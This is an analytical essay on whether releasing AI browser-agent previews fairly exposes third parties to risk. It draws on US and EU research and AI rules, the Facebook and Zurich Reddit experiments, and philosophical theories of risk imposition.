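Scandals shaped the US rules for research on human subjects. In the Tuskegee study, researchers observed poor Black men with syphilis and kept effective treatment from them long after it had become widely available. Congress created a commission on research ethics in 1974, and in 1979 the commission set out its principles in *The Belmont Report*, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes.

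The commission named three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who can't. This principle requires informed consent, which means that subjects receive the relevant information, understand it and agree voluntarily. Beneficence means avoiding harm, maximizing a study's benefits and minimizing its risks. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. The commission noted that in the nineteenth century, poor patients on hospital wards served as research subjects while private patients got most of the improved care.

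The Common Rule, a set of federal regulations, gives these principles legal force. HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) requires an institutional review board (IRB) to approve research that the rule covers, apart from some exempt categories. The board must find that the study doesn't expose people to unnecessary risk, that the remaining risk is reasonable given the benefits and the importance of the knowledge, and that subjects are chosen fairly. It can stop a study that causes unexpected serious harm.

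The Common Rule requires a consent form to start with the facts most likely to help someone decide whether to take part. If the study carries more risk than daily life or a routine examination, the form has to state whether compensation is available for injuries. The form may not ask anyone to give up a claim for negligence. Anthropic's consumer terms exclude liability for all damages, so a researcher couldn't use them as a consent form.

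### Why a preview normally falls outside the Common Rule

The Common Rule covers research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, so it normally does not apply to a consumer preview that a company pays for itself. Maryland is an exception because its law applies the federal rules to research on people regardless of who pays for it.

Even in Maryland, the rule would cover a preview only if it counted as research, defined as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A developer can argue that it only wanted to improve its own product. That argument is weaker for Anthropic, which promised to share what it learned from its browser pilot. Anthropic's experiment on 1,053 paid testers, who didn't know what the company was measuring, looks like research by any ordinary standard. But the federal rule normally wouldn't cover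 even that experiment, because it was privately funded.

The rule would also protect only some third parties. A human subject is a living person about whom an investigator obtains information, by dealing with that person or studying identifiable private information. If an engineer investigating a failed session analyses what a user's correspondent wrote about her own health, the correspondent may be a subject. A kitchen fitter who wastes an afternoon on a quote probably isn't, because nobody is collecting information about him.

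Facebook ran into these limits with an experiment on 689,003 users. For one week in January 2012, the company hid some of their friends' positive posts from one group of users and some of their friends' negative posts from another. The researchers then counted the emotional words in what the users wrote. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand. The researchers concluded that emotions can spread through a social network, though the effect was tiny.

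When the study appeared in 2014, many people were angry that nobody had asked the users for permission. The researchers had treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, although the company added research to that policy only after the experiment. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked on the study, decided that its IRB didn't need to review it because Facebook had collected the data. The journal later published an expression of concern about consent, but acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, didn't have to follow the Common Rule.

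Facebook's legal position didn't answer the moral complaint. Federal funding explains why the government can impose conditions on a study, but a subject faces the same risk whoever funds it. The definition of research matters more morally, because it separates people who take a risk for their own benefit from people who take it so that others can learn. Doctors may try an unusual treatment because they think it will help the patient, and the Belmont Report accepts that calling a treatment "experimental" doesn't make it research. But it also recommends formal research on radically new procedures at an early stage, and review of any activity with an element of research.

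By that standard, a preview resembles both treatment and research. The user is like a patient because the agent may save her an afternoon's work, while the developer collects failures to build a better product, as a researcher might. A restaurant that holds a table because of an agent's mistaken booking receives neither the agent's help nor the data on its failures.

### Van de Poel's conditions for an acceptable experiment

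Some philosophers and sociologists argue that introducing any new technology is an experiment on society. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, Ibo van de Poel (2015) writes that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, so many people may depend on it that it is hard to change. He therefore proposes introducing it gradually, watching what happens and adjusting.

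Van de Poel doesn't think individual consent can justify such an experiment. Nobody can identify everyone whom a new technology will affect, and if they all had to agree, one person could block something that would greatly benefit everyone else. People also can't get the facts they would need to decide, because some of the risks are unknown. All three problems apply to agents. Anthropic, for example, could not have listed every person whose email a pilot user's agent would read.

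He therefore started from the principles behind consent. He compared the Common Rule with two international codes of medical ethics and adapted their requirements into 16 conditions, grouped under non-maleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence, respect for autonomy and justice. The table applies them to the Claude for Chrome pilot of August 2025, which began with 1,000 subscribers, and to an imaginary launch in which Anthropic gives the same agent to everyone on the first day.

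| Principle | Condition | Pilot | Launch to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. No other reasonable way to learn about the risks | Partly met: staff trials and 123 test attacks came first, but more paid testing was possible | Not met: a pilot was possible |
| Avoiding harm | 2. Monitoring that respects privacy | Partly met: users could report faults, but many attacks are invisible to them, and session data can include other people's messages | Partly met, with far more sessions to watch |
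| Avoiding harm | 3. Ability and willingness to change or stop | Met | Able to stop, but under more commercial pressure to continue |
| Avoiding harm | 4. Containment of risk as far as reasonable | Partly met: blocked sites and permission prompts, but real accounts | Same safeguards, many more accounts |
| Avoiding harm | 5. Deliberate, gradual growth | Met | Not met |
| Avoiding harm | 6. Flexibility, so that nobody is locked in | Met | Doubtful once many people rely on the agent |
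| Avoiding harm | 7. No damage to society's ability to cope with surprises | Probably met | Doubtful: one attack could hijack many agents at once |
| Beneficence | 8. Reasonable expectation of social benefit | Met | Met, and sooner |
| Beneficence | 9. Clear division of responsibilities | Partly met: Anthropic ran the pilot, but its terms made users responsible for the agent's actions | Same |
| Autonomy | 10. Subjects know about the experiment | Users did; third parties generally didn't | Same, though users would probably read less |
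| Autonomy | 11. Approval by a democratically legitimate body | Not met | Not met |
| Autonomy | 12. Subjects can influence the experiment | Users could send feedback; third parties had no say | Same |
| Autonomy | 13. Subjects can withdraw | Users could; third parties generally couldn't | Same |
| Justice | 14. Protection or special benefit for vulnerable people | Partly met: Anthropic sought users without sensitive set-ups, but didn't screen the people their agents would deal with | Not met |
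| Justice | 15. Fair distribution of risks and benefits | Doubtful: third parties shared the risks and got little of the benefit | Doubtful, on a larger scale |
| Justice | 16. Reversible harm, or else compensation | Not met: nobody can recall a sent email, and Anthropic promised no compensation | Not met |

The pilot does much better than the launch at avoiding harm, mainly because of conditions 1 and 5. But it only partly meets condition 1. Professional attackers later got past Anthropic's safeguards far more often than its own automated attacker had, so the company evidently could still have learned a lot from paid testing when it first admitted outside users.

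The two releases are nearly the same on autonomy and justice. Keeping a preview small reduces the number of restaurants and correspondents at risk, but it doesn't inform them, give them a say or pay for their losses. Conditions 10, 12 and 13 look easy to meet if only users count as subjects. Van de Poel's worry about people who can't be identified is a good reason to count third parties too.

His condition 11 replaces everyone's individual consent with approval by a body that has a democratic mandate, so a developer can't meet it alone. The United States had no public body responsible for approving browser agents. Anthropic could still have asked an independent committee to review its plan, but a committee that a company appoints has no democratic mandate.

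Van de Poel presents the conditions as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, so counting the conditions a release meets isn't enough to decide whether it is acceptable. A developer could argue that the pilot's risks were too small to need public approval. It would have more trouble excusing the lack of compensation, because a promise to pay for proven losses would cost little if the risks really were small.

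### Whether "experiment" is the right word

Some critics of this approach say that if every new technology is an experiment, calling one an experiment explains nothing. Others think the label is irrelevant, because a stranger who loses $200 is no better or worse off if somebody learns from the loss. In *LLMs beyond the lab*, Joost Mollen (2025) notes both objections and avoids the dispute by discussing only research that people actually carry out in real-world conditions.

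Van de Poel can answer the first objection, since he calls a technology experimental only while people have little experience of using it, which excludes a new bridge of a familiar design. The boundary is still vague. He points out that nuclear power has been in use for more than fifty years, which is very little experience for judging waste storage that has to last up to 10,000 years.

Previews can fairly be called experiments. Anthropic chose a group of users, gave them something new, watched for faults and changed the product. Van de Poel's definition depends on how much experience people have with a technology, so a developer can't avoid it by dropping the "preview" label. OpenAI didn't call ChatGPT agent a preview in July 2025, but people had no more experience of using it than if it had.

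The second objection is partly right, because calling a release an experiment doesn't establish how much risk a stranger should have to bear. But developers defend early release by pointing to what they learn from it, so it is fair to ask whether they could have learned the same thing more safely, and whether they set up the release so that they would learn it.

### What real-world research adds, and what it costs

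Mollen supports the developers' claim that laboratory tests aren't enough. A benchmark, or standard test, can miss abilities nobody thought to look for, and its results may not carry over to a messier setting. It may also fail to measure what it is supposed to, particularly with a loose concept such as fairness. Forecasts are speculative. These problems are worse for large language models because even their makers can't fully explain how they work, and a larger model may do things that a smaller one couldn't.

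He then raises several ethical problems. If researchers can't tell whom a test has harmed, they can't compensate anyone. People who don't know about a test can't refuse it, and even those who do know may be unable to avoid it at work or in a government office. Companies may choose to test where oversight is weakest, and they can keep the results to themselves, which makes it harder to justify a preview by what people learn from it.

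Mollen also doubts that finding a fault early always leads to a repair, because engineers can't redesign a language model as they would a toaster. The evidence from browser agents is more encouraging. New software around an older Claude model made the model much harder to attack. His doubt applies more to a business that rents a model and can't change it.

Universities generally have to follow research ethics rules and companies often don't, so Mollen warns that risky work can move to companies. Facebook's experiment fits this pattern. Cornell decided not to review it because the company had collected the data. Mollen considers two remedies, binding rules and better ethical training for researchers. He expects rules to encourage box-ticking, but training leaves people with little protection if a company ignores it.

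### The EU's rules on real-world testing

The EU's AI Act includes something like research ethics for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those for choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. The reason, according to the Act's *Recital 141*, is that companies can develop such systems faster if they may test them in real conditions, but the tests can affect people, who need guarantees such as informed consent.

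*Article 60* of the EU AI Act requires a company that wants to run such a test to send a plan to a national regulator. If the regulator doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules that out. The test may last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. Qualified people must oversee it and be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The company must report serious incidents, and suspend or end the test if it can't reduce the danger at once. It is also liable for damage under existing law.

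*Article 61* requires the company to tell each subject before the test about its purpose, its conditions and expected length, any inconvenience, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. The subject may refuse, or withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and must receive a dated copy of the consent. Police systems may be tested without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but such a test must not have any negative effect on its subjects.

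Articles 60 and 61 have applied since 2 August 2026, as scheduled. In July 2026 the European Union extended Article 60 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices and toys. It also postponed many of the rules for finished high-risk systems, including the classification rules, which it moved to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for regulated products. A company can seek approval for a test now, but it is unclear how strictly a regulator could enforce the testing rules before the classification rules apply.

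The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems normally don't cover a consumer agent preview. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* explains that a system's classification depends heavily on its intended purpose. The European Commission released those guidelines, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), for consultation in May. A general browser agent for shopping and email isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. It might come under the rules if its developer advertised it for ranking job applicants, because the Act defines a system's purpose partly by its promotional material.

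Article 60 also covers only tests done before a product goes on the market. A developer that offers an agent to subscribers across the EU has probably put it on the market already, even if it calls the agent a preview. If the agent were high-risk, the developer would have to meet the full requirements for finished products once those apply.

Many previews would have failed Article 60's conditions anyway. Anthropic's beta of computer use ran for 22 months, but the article limits tests to 12. It also requires that a system's decisions be reversible, which would be hard to ensure for an agent that sends emails or buys things. A developer could comply by having the agent draft messages and leaving the user to send them, but the agent would then do much less on its own.

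Even full compliance might not help third parties. The Act defines a subject as someone who "participates in testing in real-world conditions". A job applicant assessed by the system presumably participates, but it is doubtful that a restaurant owner does so by receiving a booking. The EU's consent rule could therefore have the same gap as the Common Rule. The regulator's approval matters more for such people, because it doesn't depend on finding them first. It also comes close to van de Poel's condition 11, although democratic control is weak when a test counts as approved if the regulator doesn't respond within 30 days.

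### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Prior review doesn't guarantee that researchers will treat people well. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich tested how persuasive AI could be by using AI models to write more than 1,000 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Some comments were written in the voice of invented people, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For others, a model first used the reader's earlier posts to guess their age, sex and politics.

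The forum forbids undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers told its moderators only afterwards. When the moderators told the members in April 2025, they were furious, and Reddit threatened legal action. The researchers replied that the subject was important, that they had checked each comment before posting it and that asking for consent would have spoiled the experiment. They later agreed not to publish the results.

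A university ethics committee had looked at the plan beforehand. It advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The moderators also complained that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee. An IRB under the Common Rule has more power, since it can refuse or halt a study.

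Like people who receive an agent's email, the forum's members thought they were dealing with a person and had no chance to refuse. The experiment was worse than an ordinary preview in one respect, because the researchers deceived people on purpose. But if a thousand preview users had told their agents to win arguments on the same forum, its members could have received similar comments, and no ethics committee would have seen the plan.

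### Meyer's defence of experiments

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and lawyer, thinks the public often objects to the wrong thing. Companies and governments constantly impose untested practices on everyone, and few people complain. But when someone tries two practices on different groups to find out which is better, people call it an experiment and object. Meyer calls this the "A/B illusion", after the A/B test, in which a company shows different versions of a product to randomly chosen users.

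Meyer applied the argument to Facebook. The company was already choosing which posts each user saw, and nobody knew how that affected users' moods. Some earlier research suggested that friends' cheerful posts made people feel worse, so the ordinary feed might itself have been harmful. Meyer argued that an IRB could reasonably have approved the experiment without full consent because the added risk was so small. She and other ethicists also warned that companies would respond to public outrage by continuing to experiment without publishing the results.

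In 16 studies with 5,873 people, Meyer and colleagues (2019) compared how people judge policies with how they judge randomized trials of those policies. In one example, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety steps when they insert a tube into a patient's vein. The director can print the steps on doctors' badges, hang them on a poster, or try each method on a random half of the patients. People tended to rate the trial as less appropriate than using either method for all patients.

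Other researchers disputed how general this dislike of experiments is. Robert Mislavsky and colleagues found that people disliked a company's experiment about as much as they disliked its worst option, which would be a reasonable way to judge an experiment. Meyer's group replied with data showing that many people approved of both options but still objected to comparing them. Some people probably do dislike experiments themselves, but that doesn't explain every objection.

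If Anthropic had been certain to release its browser agent in August 2025, Meyer's argument would strongly favour the pilot over a launch to everyone. People who accept ordinary product launches have little reason to condemn a smaller, more careful one just because the company admits that it is learning. The argument gives weaker support for releasing the agent at all. The hospital has to remind its doctors somehow, and both the badge and the poster are harmless. But a developer doesn't have to release its agent, and 11.2% of test attacks on this one succeeded, so it wasn't clearly fit for everyone.

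Most previews also lack the fair comparison that Meyer values. Even when Anthropic compared manual approval with automated review, users chose their own mode. Meyer's argument would apply to a trial that assigned modes at random, because both were already in use.

For rare harms, a fair comparison takes a great many sessions. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs about

16 × p(1 − p) / d²

sessions to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, where p is the average rate of harm and d is the difference between the groups. Suppose one safeguard lets the agent harm a third party in 2 sessions out of 10,000 and another in 1 out of 10,000 (both rates are invented). Each group then needs about 240,000 sessions. If every user starts one session a day, a pilot with 1,000 users would take 480 days, and a product with a million users would take about 12 hours.

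However many users take part, the trial's 480,000 sessions would harm about 72 third parties. If the agent is already on sale, those sessions would take place anyway and would harm 48 or 96 people, depending on which safeguard the developer happened to choose. In that case, the trial adds no harm on average, and it shows which safeguard to keep. If the agent isn't yet on sale, all 72 people would have avoided harm if the developer had waited.

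## When it is fair to put people at risk without their agreement

The 72 third parties in that invented trial never agreed to it, but this alone doesn't make the trial wrong. Someone who drives to a shop puts every pedestrian on the way at slight risk and can't ask them all first. If people needed consent for every risk they imposed, nobody could drive, fry food in a block of flats or throw a frisbee in a park. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

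Many philosophers still believe that people have a right not to be put at risk, as Smith (2024) notes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two ways to limit that right, either by counting only risks above some threshold as violations or by letting people override the right if they accept a duty to compensate. Both have serious practical problems.

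The problem with a risk threshold is that it can make the same release of an agent acceptable or unacceptable, depending on whose conduct is judged. Suppose the limit is a one-in-a-million chance of harm, and each session with an agent has a one-in-two-million chance of harming a stranger. No single session exceeds the limit, so each user's conduct is acceptable. But a developer whose users run ten million sessions should expect five victims, so the developer's conduct is not.

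Smith suggests considering how abnormal a harm would be as well as how probable. A brake failure in a well-maintained car is abnormal and needs explaining, but it is normal for a preview agent to misread a vague request. If Smith is right, an agent's mistakes can matter more than their low probability suggests.

### Total benefit

Utilitarians accept a risk if its expected benefits, added up over everyone, exceed its expected harms. Suppose a preview saves a million users $1 worth of time each and costs 100 strangers $2,000 each. The benefits exceed the harms by $800,000, so utilitarians would let the developer go ahead. By the same reasoning, they permit driving and require any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

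But the total doesn't depend on who gains and who loses. The 100 strangers lose $2,000 each so that other people can save a dollar, and the total would be the same if those strangers were the poorest people in the country. According to *Utilitarianism and Research Ethics*, this reasoning also seems to recommend harming or exploiting a few people whenever that would bring a useful treatment to many sooner, which research ethics forbids.

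A utilitarian can reply that people who expect companies to experiment on them will become fearful and distrustful, and that these harms count too. That may be true, but it makes the strangers' protection depend on whether the total harm outweighs the benefit.

### Reciprocity

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the legal scholar George Fletcher compared the risks that people impose on each other. Two careful drivers expose each other to much the same danger, so neither owes the other anything merely for being on the road. A pilot who flies over a house endangers the people inside, but they don't endanger him, so he should pay if the plane falls on them, however carefully he flew. Fletcher was asking who should pay for accidents, but the comparison also helps in judging whether a risk is fair.

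Early previews do badly if fairness requires people to expose each other to similar risks. When only 1,000 people had Claude for Chrome, hardly any of their correspondents could expose them to the same risk. The risk will become more mutual as agents spread, but only between people who use them. A kitchen fitter whose customer uses an agent will never be able to expose Anthropic to a comparable risk.

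Imposing a risk can also be wrong when the risk is mutual. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, imagine two drunk drivers who endanger each other equally. Neither driver's recklessness makes the other's acceptable.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks it is acceptable to expose someone to a risk only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Careful driving meets this condition for most pedestrians, because they also rely on buses, deliveries and ambulances. Drunk driving doesn't, because a system that tolerated it would leave almost everyone worse off.

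It is hard to decide what counts as the system. A restaurant owner probably gains from digital technology as a whole, but she loses from browser agents if most of the bookings they bring her are no-shows. A developer could make almost any risk count as fair by defining the system broadly enough. The narrower definition is fairer here because she could keep the rest of digital technology without the preview.

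### Compensation in place of consent

The American philosopher Robert Nozick considered letting people infringe each other's rights as long as they pay full compensation. People could then carry on with ordinary activities that put others at risk. A driver, for example, wouldn't need every pedestrian's permission but would have to pay anyone he hit.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick raised two objections to a general rule that people may harm others if they compensate them. The first is that if anyone could break a stranger's arm and pay for it, people would live in fear, and those who were never harmed would receive nothing for that fear. The second is that full compensation only puts the victim back where she was. Suppose a man would pay $900 for a place on a full course, and a woman who has one would give it up for $500. If his AI agent takes her place without asking and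 he pays her $500 afterwards, he keeps the whole $400 gain. If he had asked first, she could have bargained for a share.

Compensation therefore works best for risks that don't frighten people and are too small and scattered to negotiate in advance. Many agent mistakes fit this description. But victims often can't trace the agent, and compensation can't undo the harm once a stranger has read a confidential email. Maheshwari and Nyholm add that compensation may leave the relationship unchanged, because the company that paid can expose the same people again whenever it likes.

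### What each person could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon, another American philosopher, judges an act by whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that permits it. He compares the objections of individuals and doesn't add them together, so the objections of a million people who would each lose a dollar can't outweigh the objection of one person who would lose her livelihood.

*Risks and impositions*, a discussion on a philosophy forum, quotes a passage from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) in which Scanlon considers a principle that lets a dangerous project go ahead if those in charge take a certain level of care. Someone who is seriously injured despite the precautions has an obvious reason to reject this principle, but people who benefit from such projects may have good reason to reject a stricter one.

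Philosophers disagree about whether to compare these objections before or after the outcome is known. Suppose a preview affects a million people who don't use agents. Each of them gains $5 from safer agents later, but ten of them will lose $5,000 each, and nobody knows in advance which ten. Beforehand, each person has a 1-in-100,000 chance of the loss, which is an expected cost of five cents, so nobody has much reason to object. Afterwards, ten people have lost $5,000 each, while stopping the preview would have cost each of the others only $5, so the ten have by far the stronger objection.

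Judging a risk by the harm it turns out to cause can again rule out ordinary activities such as flying. Planes occasionally kill people on the ground, and those people's objection to allowing flights is stronger than any traveller's objection to having to take a train. Scanlon answers that a project can be permissible even though someone dies, provided the people running it take enough care, but this leaves open how much care is enough.

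Judging a risk beforehand makes its fairness depend on what the developer knows. If the developer learns that the ten victims will be guesthouse owners with a particular booking system, those owners' expected loss rises above five cents and they can reasonably object. A developer could then avoid objections by not finding out who would be harmed. To prevent this, the comparison has to include whatever the developer could have found out with reasonable effort.

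### The complaint of domination

Maheshwari and Nyholm begin with residents of Chandler, Arizona, who slashed the tyres of Google's self-driving cars and threw rocks at them. One of the cars had nearly hit a resident's ten-year-old son. The resident's wife complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test."

Her complaint doesn't depend on an injury. Maheshwari and Nyholm explain it with the republican idea of freedom, which holds that people are unfree if someone else can interfere with their choices at will and with impunity, even if that person never does. Self-driving car companies had moved tests from California to Arizona to avoid stricter rules, and no procedure required anyone to consult the residents, so the companies alone decided how safe it was to walk down the street.

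A developer has similar power over the people its preview affects. It decides when to release the agent, which safeguards are good enough and when to admit more users. A restaurant can escape this power only by giving up online bookings, which would lose it customers. Maheshwari and Nyholm treat domination as a matter of degree. Journalists, courts and attorneys general can act against the developer, so its power has some limits, but the person whose booking an agent cancels has very little control.

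One objection is that a frisbee player also exposes strangers to a risk at his own discretion. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that domination is always a reason against imposing a risk, but that the benefits often outweigh it in everyday cases. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier statement that domination is likely to make a risk impermissible whatever its benefits. If benefits can outweigh domination, their account needs another theory to determine when they do. The account is more useful for choosing a remedy, because it recommends giving the people at risk a part in the decision and a way to contest it, which money alone doesn't provide.

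### Bystanders in medical research

Medical researchers face the same problem with bystanders, people a study puts at risk even though they aren't participants. The bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman, who began writing about them in 2005, uses the term only for identifiable people or groups harmed directly by the research, not by later uses of its findings.

In some trials of possible HIV cures, participants stop taking their antiretroviral drugs so that researchers can see whether the virus returns. If it does, they can infect their sexual partners. The US Office for Human Research Protections held a workshop on such risks in September 2021. According to the office's *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021), the physician Donn Colby told attendees about two participants who had infected regular partners, even though the researchers had counselled those partners. Researchers choose participants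 who have followed instructions reliably, but they can't control what people do at home and may never learn of casual partners.

Warning a partner can also reveal that a participant has HIV. Developers have less excuse for not warning people, because an email footer saying that an agent handles the inbox reveals little about the user.

US rules set no specific limit on the risk to bystanders and don't require their consent, as *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* points out. UW Medicine's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability* summed up the position as "No one is on the hook". Researchers and ethicists disagree about what the limit should be:

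| Proposed limit | Argument for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Bystanders haven't consented and may not know how to protect themselves | It can stop valuable research |
| Minimal, meaning no more than the risks of daily life | Rules already apply this limit to many participants who don't give consent | It ignores how many people face the risk |
| Reasonable, given the value of the research and the alternatives | Accident law lets people impose such risks on each other | People disagree about what is reasonable |

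In 2017, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked an expert group whether to fund a study that would deliberately infect volunteers with the Zika virus. The group applied the strictest limit. Nobody knew how long the volunteers could infect others, and the group advised against going ahead. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a lawyer and bioethicist in the group, later argued that "near zero" gives bystanders more protection than participants who haven't consented get, and that minimal risk is the better comparison. She said that whether to allow more than minimal risk depends on whether research is special or just another activity that puts people at risk.

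Hausman (2007), in *Third-Party Risks in Research*, took the opposite view. Participants usually understand a risk, consent to it and sometimes get something in return, while bystanders may face a risk they don't know about and can't escape. He therefore thinks bystanders need stricter protection of other kinds.

Hausman was replying to David Resnik and Richard Sharp, who had argued in 2006 that institutional review boards (IRBs) should protect bystanders too. He objected that IRBs review only research on human subjects, although experiments on plants or nanotechnology can also endanger the public. He also thought that the people at risk should have a say through representative institutions, and an IRB isn't one. At the workshop he still doubted that IRBs would protect bystanders well, but he couldn't name an obvious alternative.

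Kimmelman wants IRBs to have a narrower role. They would ask whether a study puts bystanders at risk and whether someone is already managing that risk, and they would require changes if nobody is. SACHRP, a federal advisory committee, largely agreed in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022). It recommended that IRBs consider only direct, foreseeable risks that are greater than minimal. It also cited a precedent for compensation. From 1975 the US government made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren of men in the Tuskegee study. These relatives had probably caught syphilis as a result of the study.

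An IRB that followed this advice would probably ignore mistaken emails from a preview agent, even a million of them, because receiving one is an ordinary annoyance. The limit suits a trial with 40 participants better than software with millions of users. A hijacked agent that leaks confidential messages is a stronger case for review. Seema Shah, a bioethicist at the workshop, urged particular caution about unusual risks, because people can't take precautions against a danger they don't expect.

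### A site operator, a recipient and a customer

A hotel owner might forbid agents on her website, but still get a booking from one that looks like an ordinary browser, for a user who never arrives. A stranger might receive an email that an agent meant for the user's accountant, and spend a minute working out that it isn't for him. The woman from the earlier example loses her place on a course and $200 on a flight.

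| Test | Hotel owner who bans agents | Stranger who gets the email | Woman who loses her place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total benefit | Acceptable if other people gain more than she loses | Acceptable | Doubtful: the user gains what she loses, and she also loses $200 |
| Reciprocity | Unfair unless agents bring her more than they cost | Fair: everyone misaddresses an email sometimes | Unfair |
| Compensation | Pay for the empty room | Too small to pay for | Pay the $200 and restore her place if possible |
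| Reasonable rejection | Depends on her reasons and on the cost of respecting the ban | He can't reasonably object to an occasional mistake | She can object, unless the risk was tiny and the developer took enough care |
| Domination | Strong complaint: the user and developer ignored her refusal | Weak complaint | Strong complaint: she had no warning and no way to contest it |

The theories agree most about the email. Nobody could use email if they first needed consent to risk a harmless mistake. The theories give a different answer if the email contains someone's medical history, but then the patient has the strongest complaint, and may never have heard of the user or the stranger.

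Most of them also support the woman. *The Ethics of Research That May Disadvantage Others* (2020) helps to explain why by distinguishing research that harms bystanders directly, for example by infecting them, from research that gives participants an advantage in competing for something scarce. The agent harmed the woman directly because it took a place she already had. If it had only beaten her to the last free place, she would have lost a competition. The developer could pass only a test that judges risks beforehand, and only if it had taken enough care and the chance of such a cancellation was tiny.

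The theories disagree about the hotel. Unlike the other two, the owner had considered the matter and refused, so we can't assume she would have agreed if asked. That gives her a stronger complaint about domination than the size of her loss suggests. But a refusal can't always be decisive. If she banned screen readers, the software that reads pages aloud to blind people, her blind customers could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it.

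Jonathan Herington, a philosopher at the workshop, suggested that people might have a veto over risks to their bodies, their consciences or their equality as citizens. An empty hotel room is not a risk of this kind, so the owner has a better claim to know that an agent is booking, and to ask it for a deposit, than to keep every agent out.

### Whether small harms now prevent larger ones later

Developers defend early release by arguing that a few small failures now will prevent worse ones later. Suppose a preview costs strangers C in total, and a hidden flaw would cost them H if it survived into later products. Let f be the chance that the preview reveals the flaw, r the chance that the developer then fixes it, and a the chance that other tests would have led to the same fix. If these chances are independent, the preview prevents more harm than it causes only when

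f × r × (1 − a) × H > C.

In an invented example, C = $20,000, H = $1 million, f = 0.5 and r = 0.8. If other tests had a 90% chance of success, the preview prevents $40,000 of harm and passes. If that chance is above 95%, the preview fails. The argument is therefore stronger for the odd requests of ordinary users than for attacks that paid testers could find.

The formula also assumes that the later harm would otherwise happen. This is true of a vaccine trial, because the virus spreads whether or not anyone runs the trial. But agents cause later harm only if companies choose to release them. A developer can't justify harming people now by promising to harm fewer later if it could avoid both harms by waiting. It can reply that rivals will release agents anyway. In that case, H should include only harm that would happen even if the developer held back, but that the lessons it shares could prevent.

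The Zika group also thought the study's value was too low to justify the risk, partly because the companies developing vaccines didn't plan to wait for the results. Similarly, if a developer will admit a million users to a preview next month whatever the pilot shows, the pilot's lessons will come too late to protect the people those users correspond with.

### Whether the people harmed also benefit

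*The ethics of clinical trials* explains that the people who gain from a trial's results aren't the ones who bore its risks. With agents, the two groups overlap somewhat more. Restaurants receive many bookings, so they suffer more than most from an agent's early mistakes and gain more than most when developers fix them. But the fixes only make restaurants better off than they would be in a future full of careless agents. A restaurant that gets no extra customers from agents is still worse off than it would be if agents didn't exist.

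The developer benefits more reliably, since it gets both the revenue and the lessons. It also decides which lessons to look for. Mollen observes that companies now do much of the research on AI and may favor questions that bring quick profits over those that matter to society. A developer may therefore learn why users abandon purchases before it learns how many shops had to cancel orders.

### Whether the learning requires the harm

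When an agent addresses an email to the wrong person, it has made the mistake before it sends the email. If the software stopped the email at that point, the developer could still learn what went wrong, and that person would never know. The same is true of a mistakenly cancelled booking, if the developer can recognise the cancellation before the agent sends it. In these cases, the developer can learn from the mistake without anyone being harmed. The developer can still argue that checking every message before it is sent would make the agent too slow to be useful, but that argument rests on convenience rather than the need to learn.

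Other mistakes look correct until somebody complains. A developer might not realise that its agent's enquiries mislead tradespeople until several of them have driven to the wrong town. The developer learns of the mistake through the harm it causes, so the tradespeople are in effect unpaid test subjects. Kantians, who hold that nobody may use people merely as a means, will object to this most strongly. A utilitarian may accept it if the lesson is valuable enough.

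The developer learns nothing from some of the harm an agent causes. A fitter who wastes an afternoon on an agent's enquiry, for example, has no way to report it, so nobody can justify his loss by saying that the developer learned from it.

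## Protections for people affected by someone else's agent

Few people affected by someone else's agent have anywhere to report an experience like the fitter's. Public documents about agents often mention effects on other people but rarely describe anything those people can do about the effects.

### What developers and researchers disclose

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about systems that act for people: 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. They chose documents that described the software around the model in detail, so the sample isn't representative. One researcher recorded how clearly each document described certain functions. A way to challenge an action counted as clear only if it led to a review or a remedy, so a feedback form alone wasn't enough.

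| Function | Clearly described | Partly described | Unclear, absent or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Records of what the agent did | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 |
| A pause before consequential actions | 6 | 40 | 17 |
| A way to undo or repair harm | 2 | 38 | 23 |
| A way to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 34 |

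Thirty documents clearly described effects on third parties, but they rarely explained how an affected person would hear about an agent's action, identify it to the company or challenge it. The only clear description of how to challenge an action came from work on AI in general, not on agents.

No second researcher checked the coding. A paper about how agents use tools is also unlikely to describe a complaint channel, and companies may have protections that they don't publish. Unpublished monitoring can still stop a harmful email, but people can't use a complaint channel if they can't find it.

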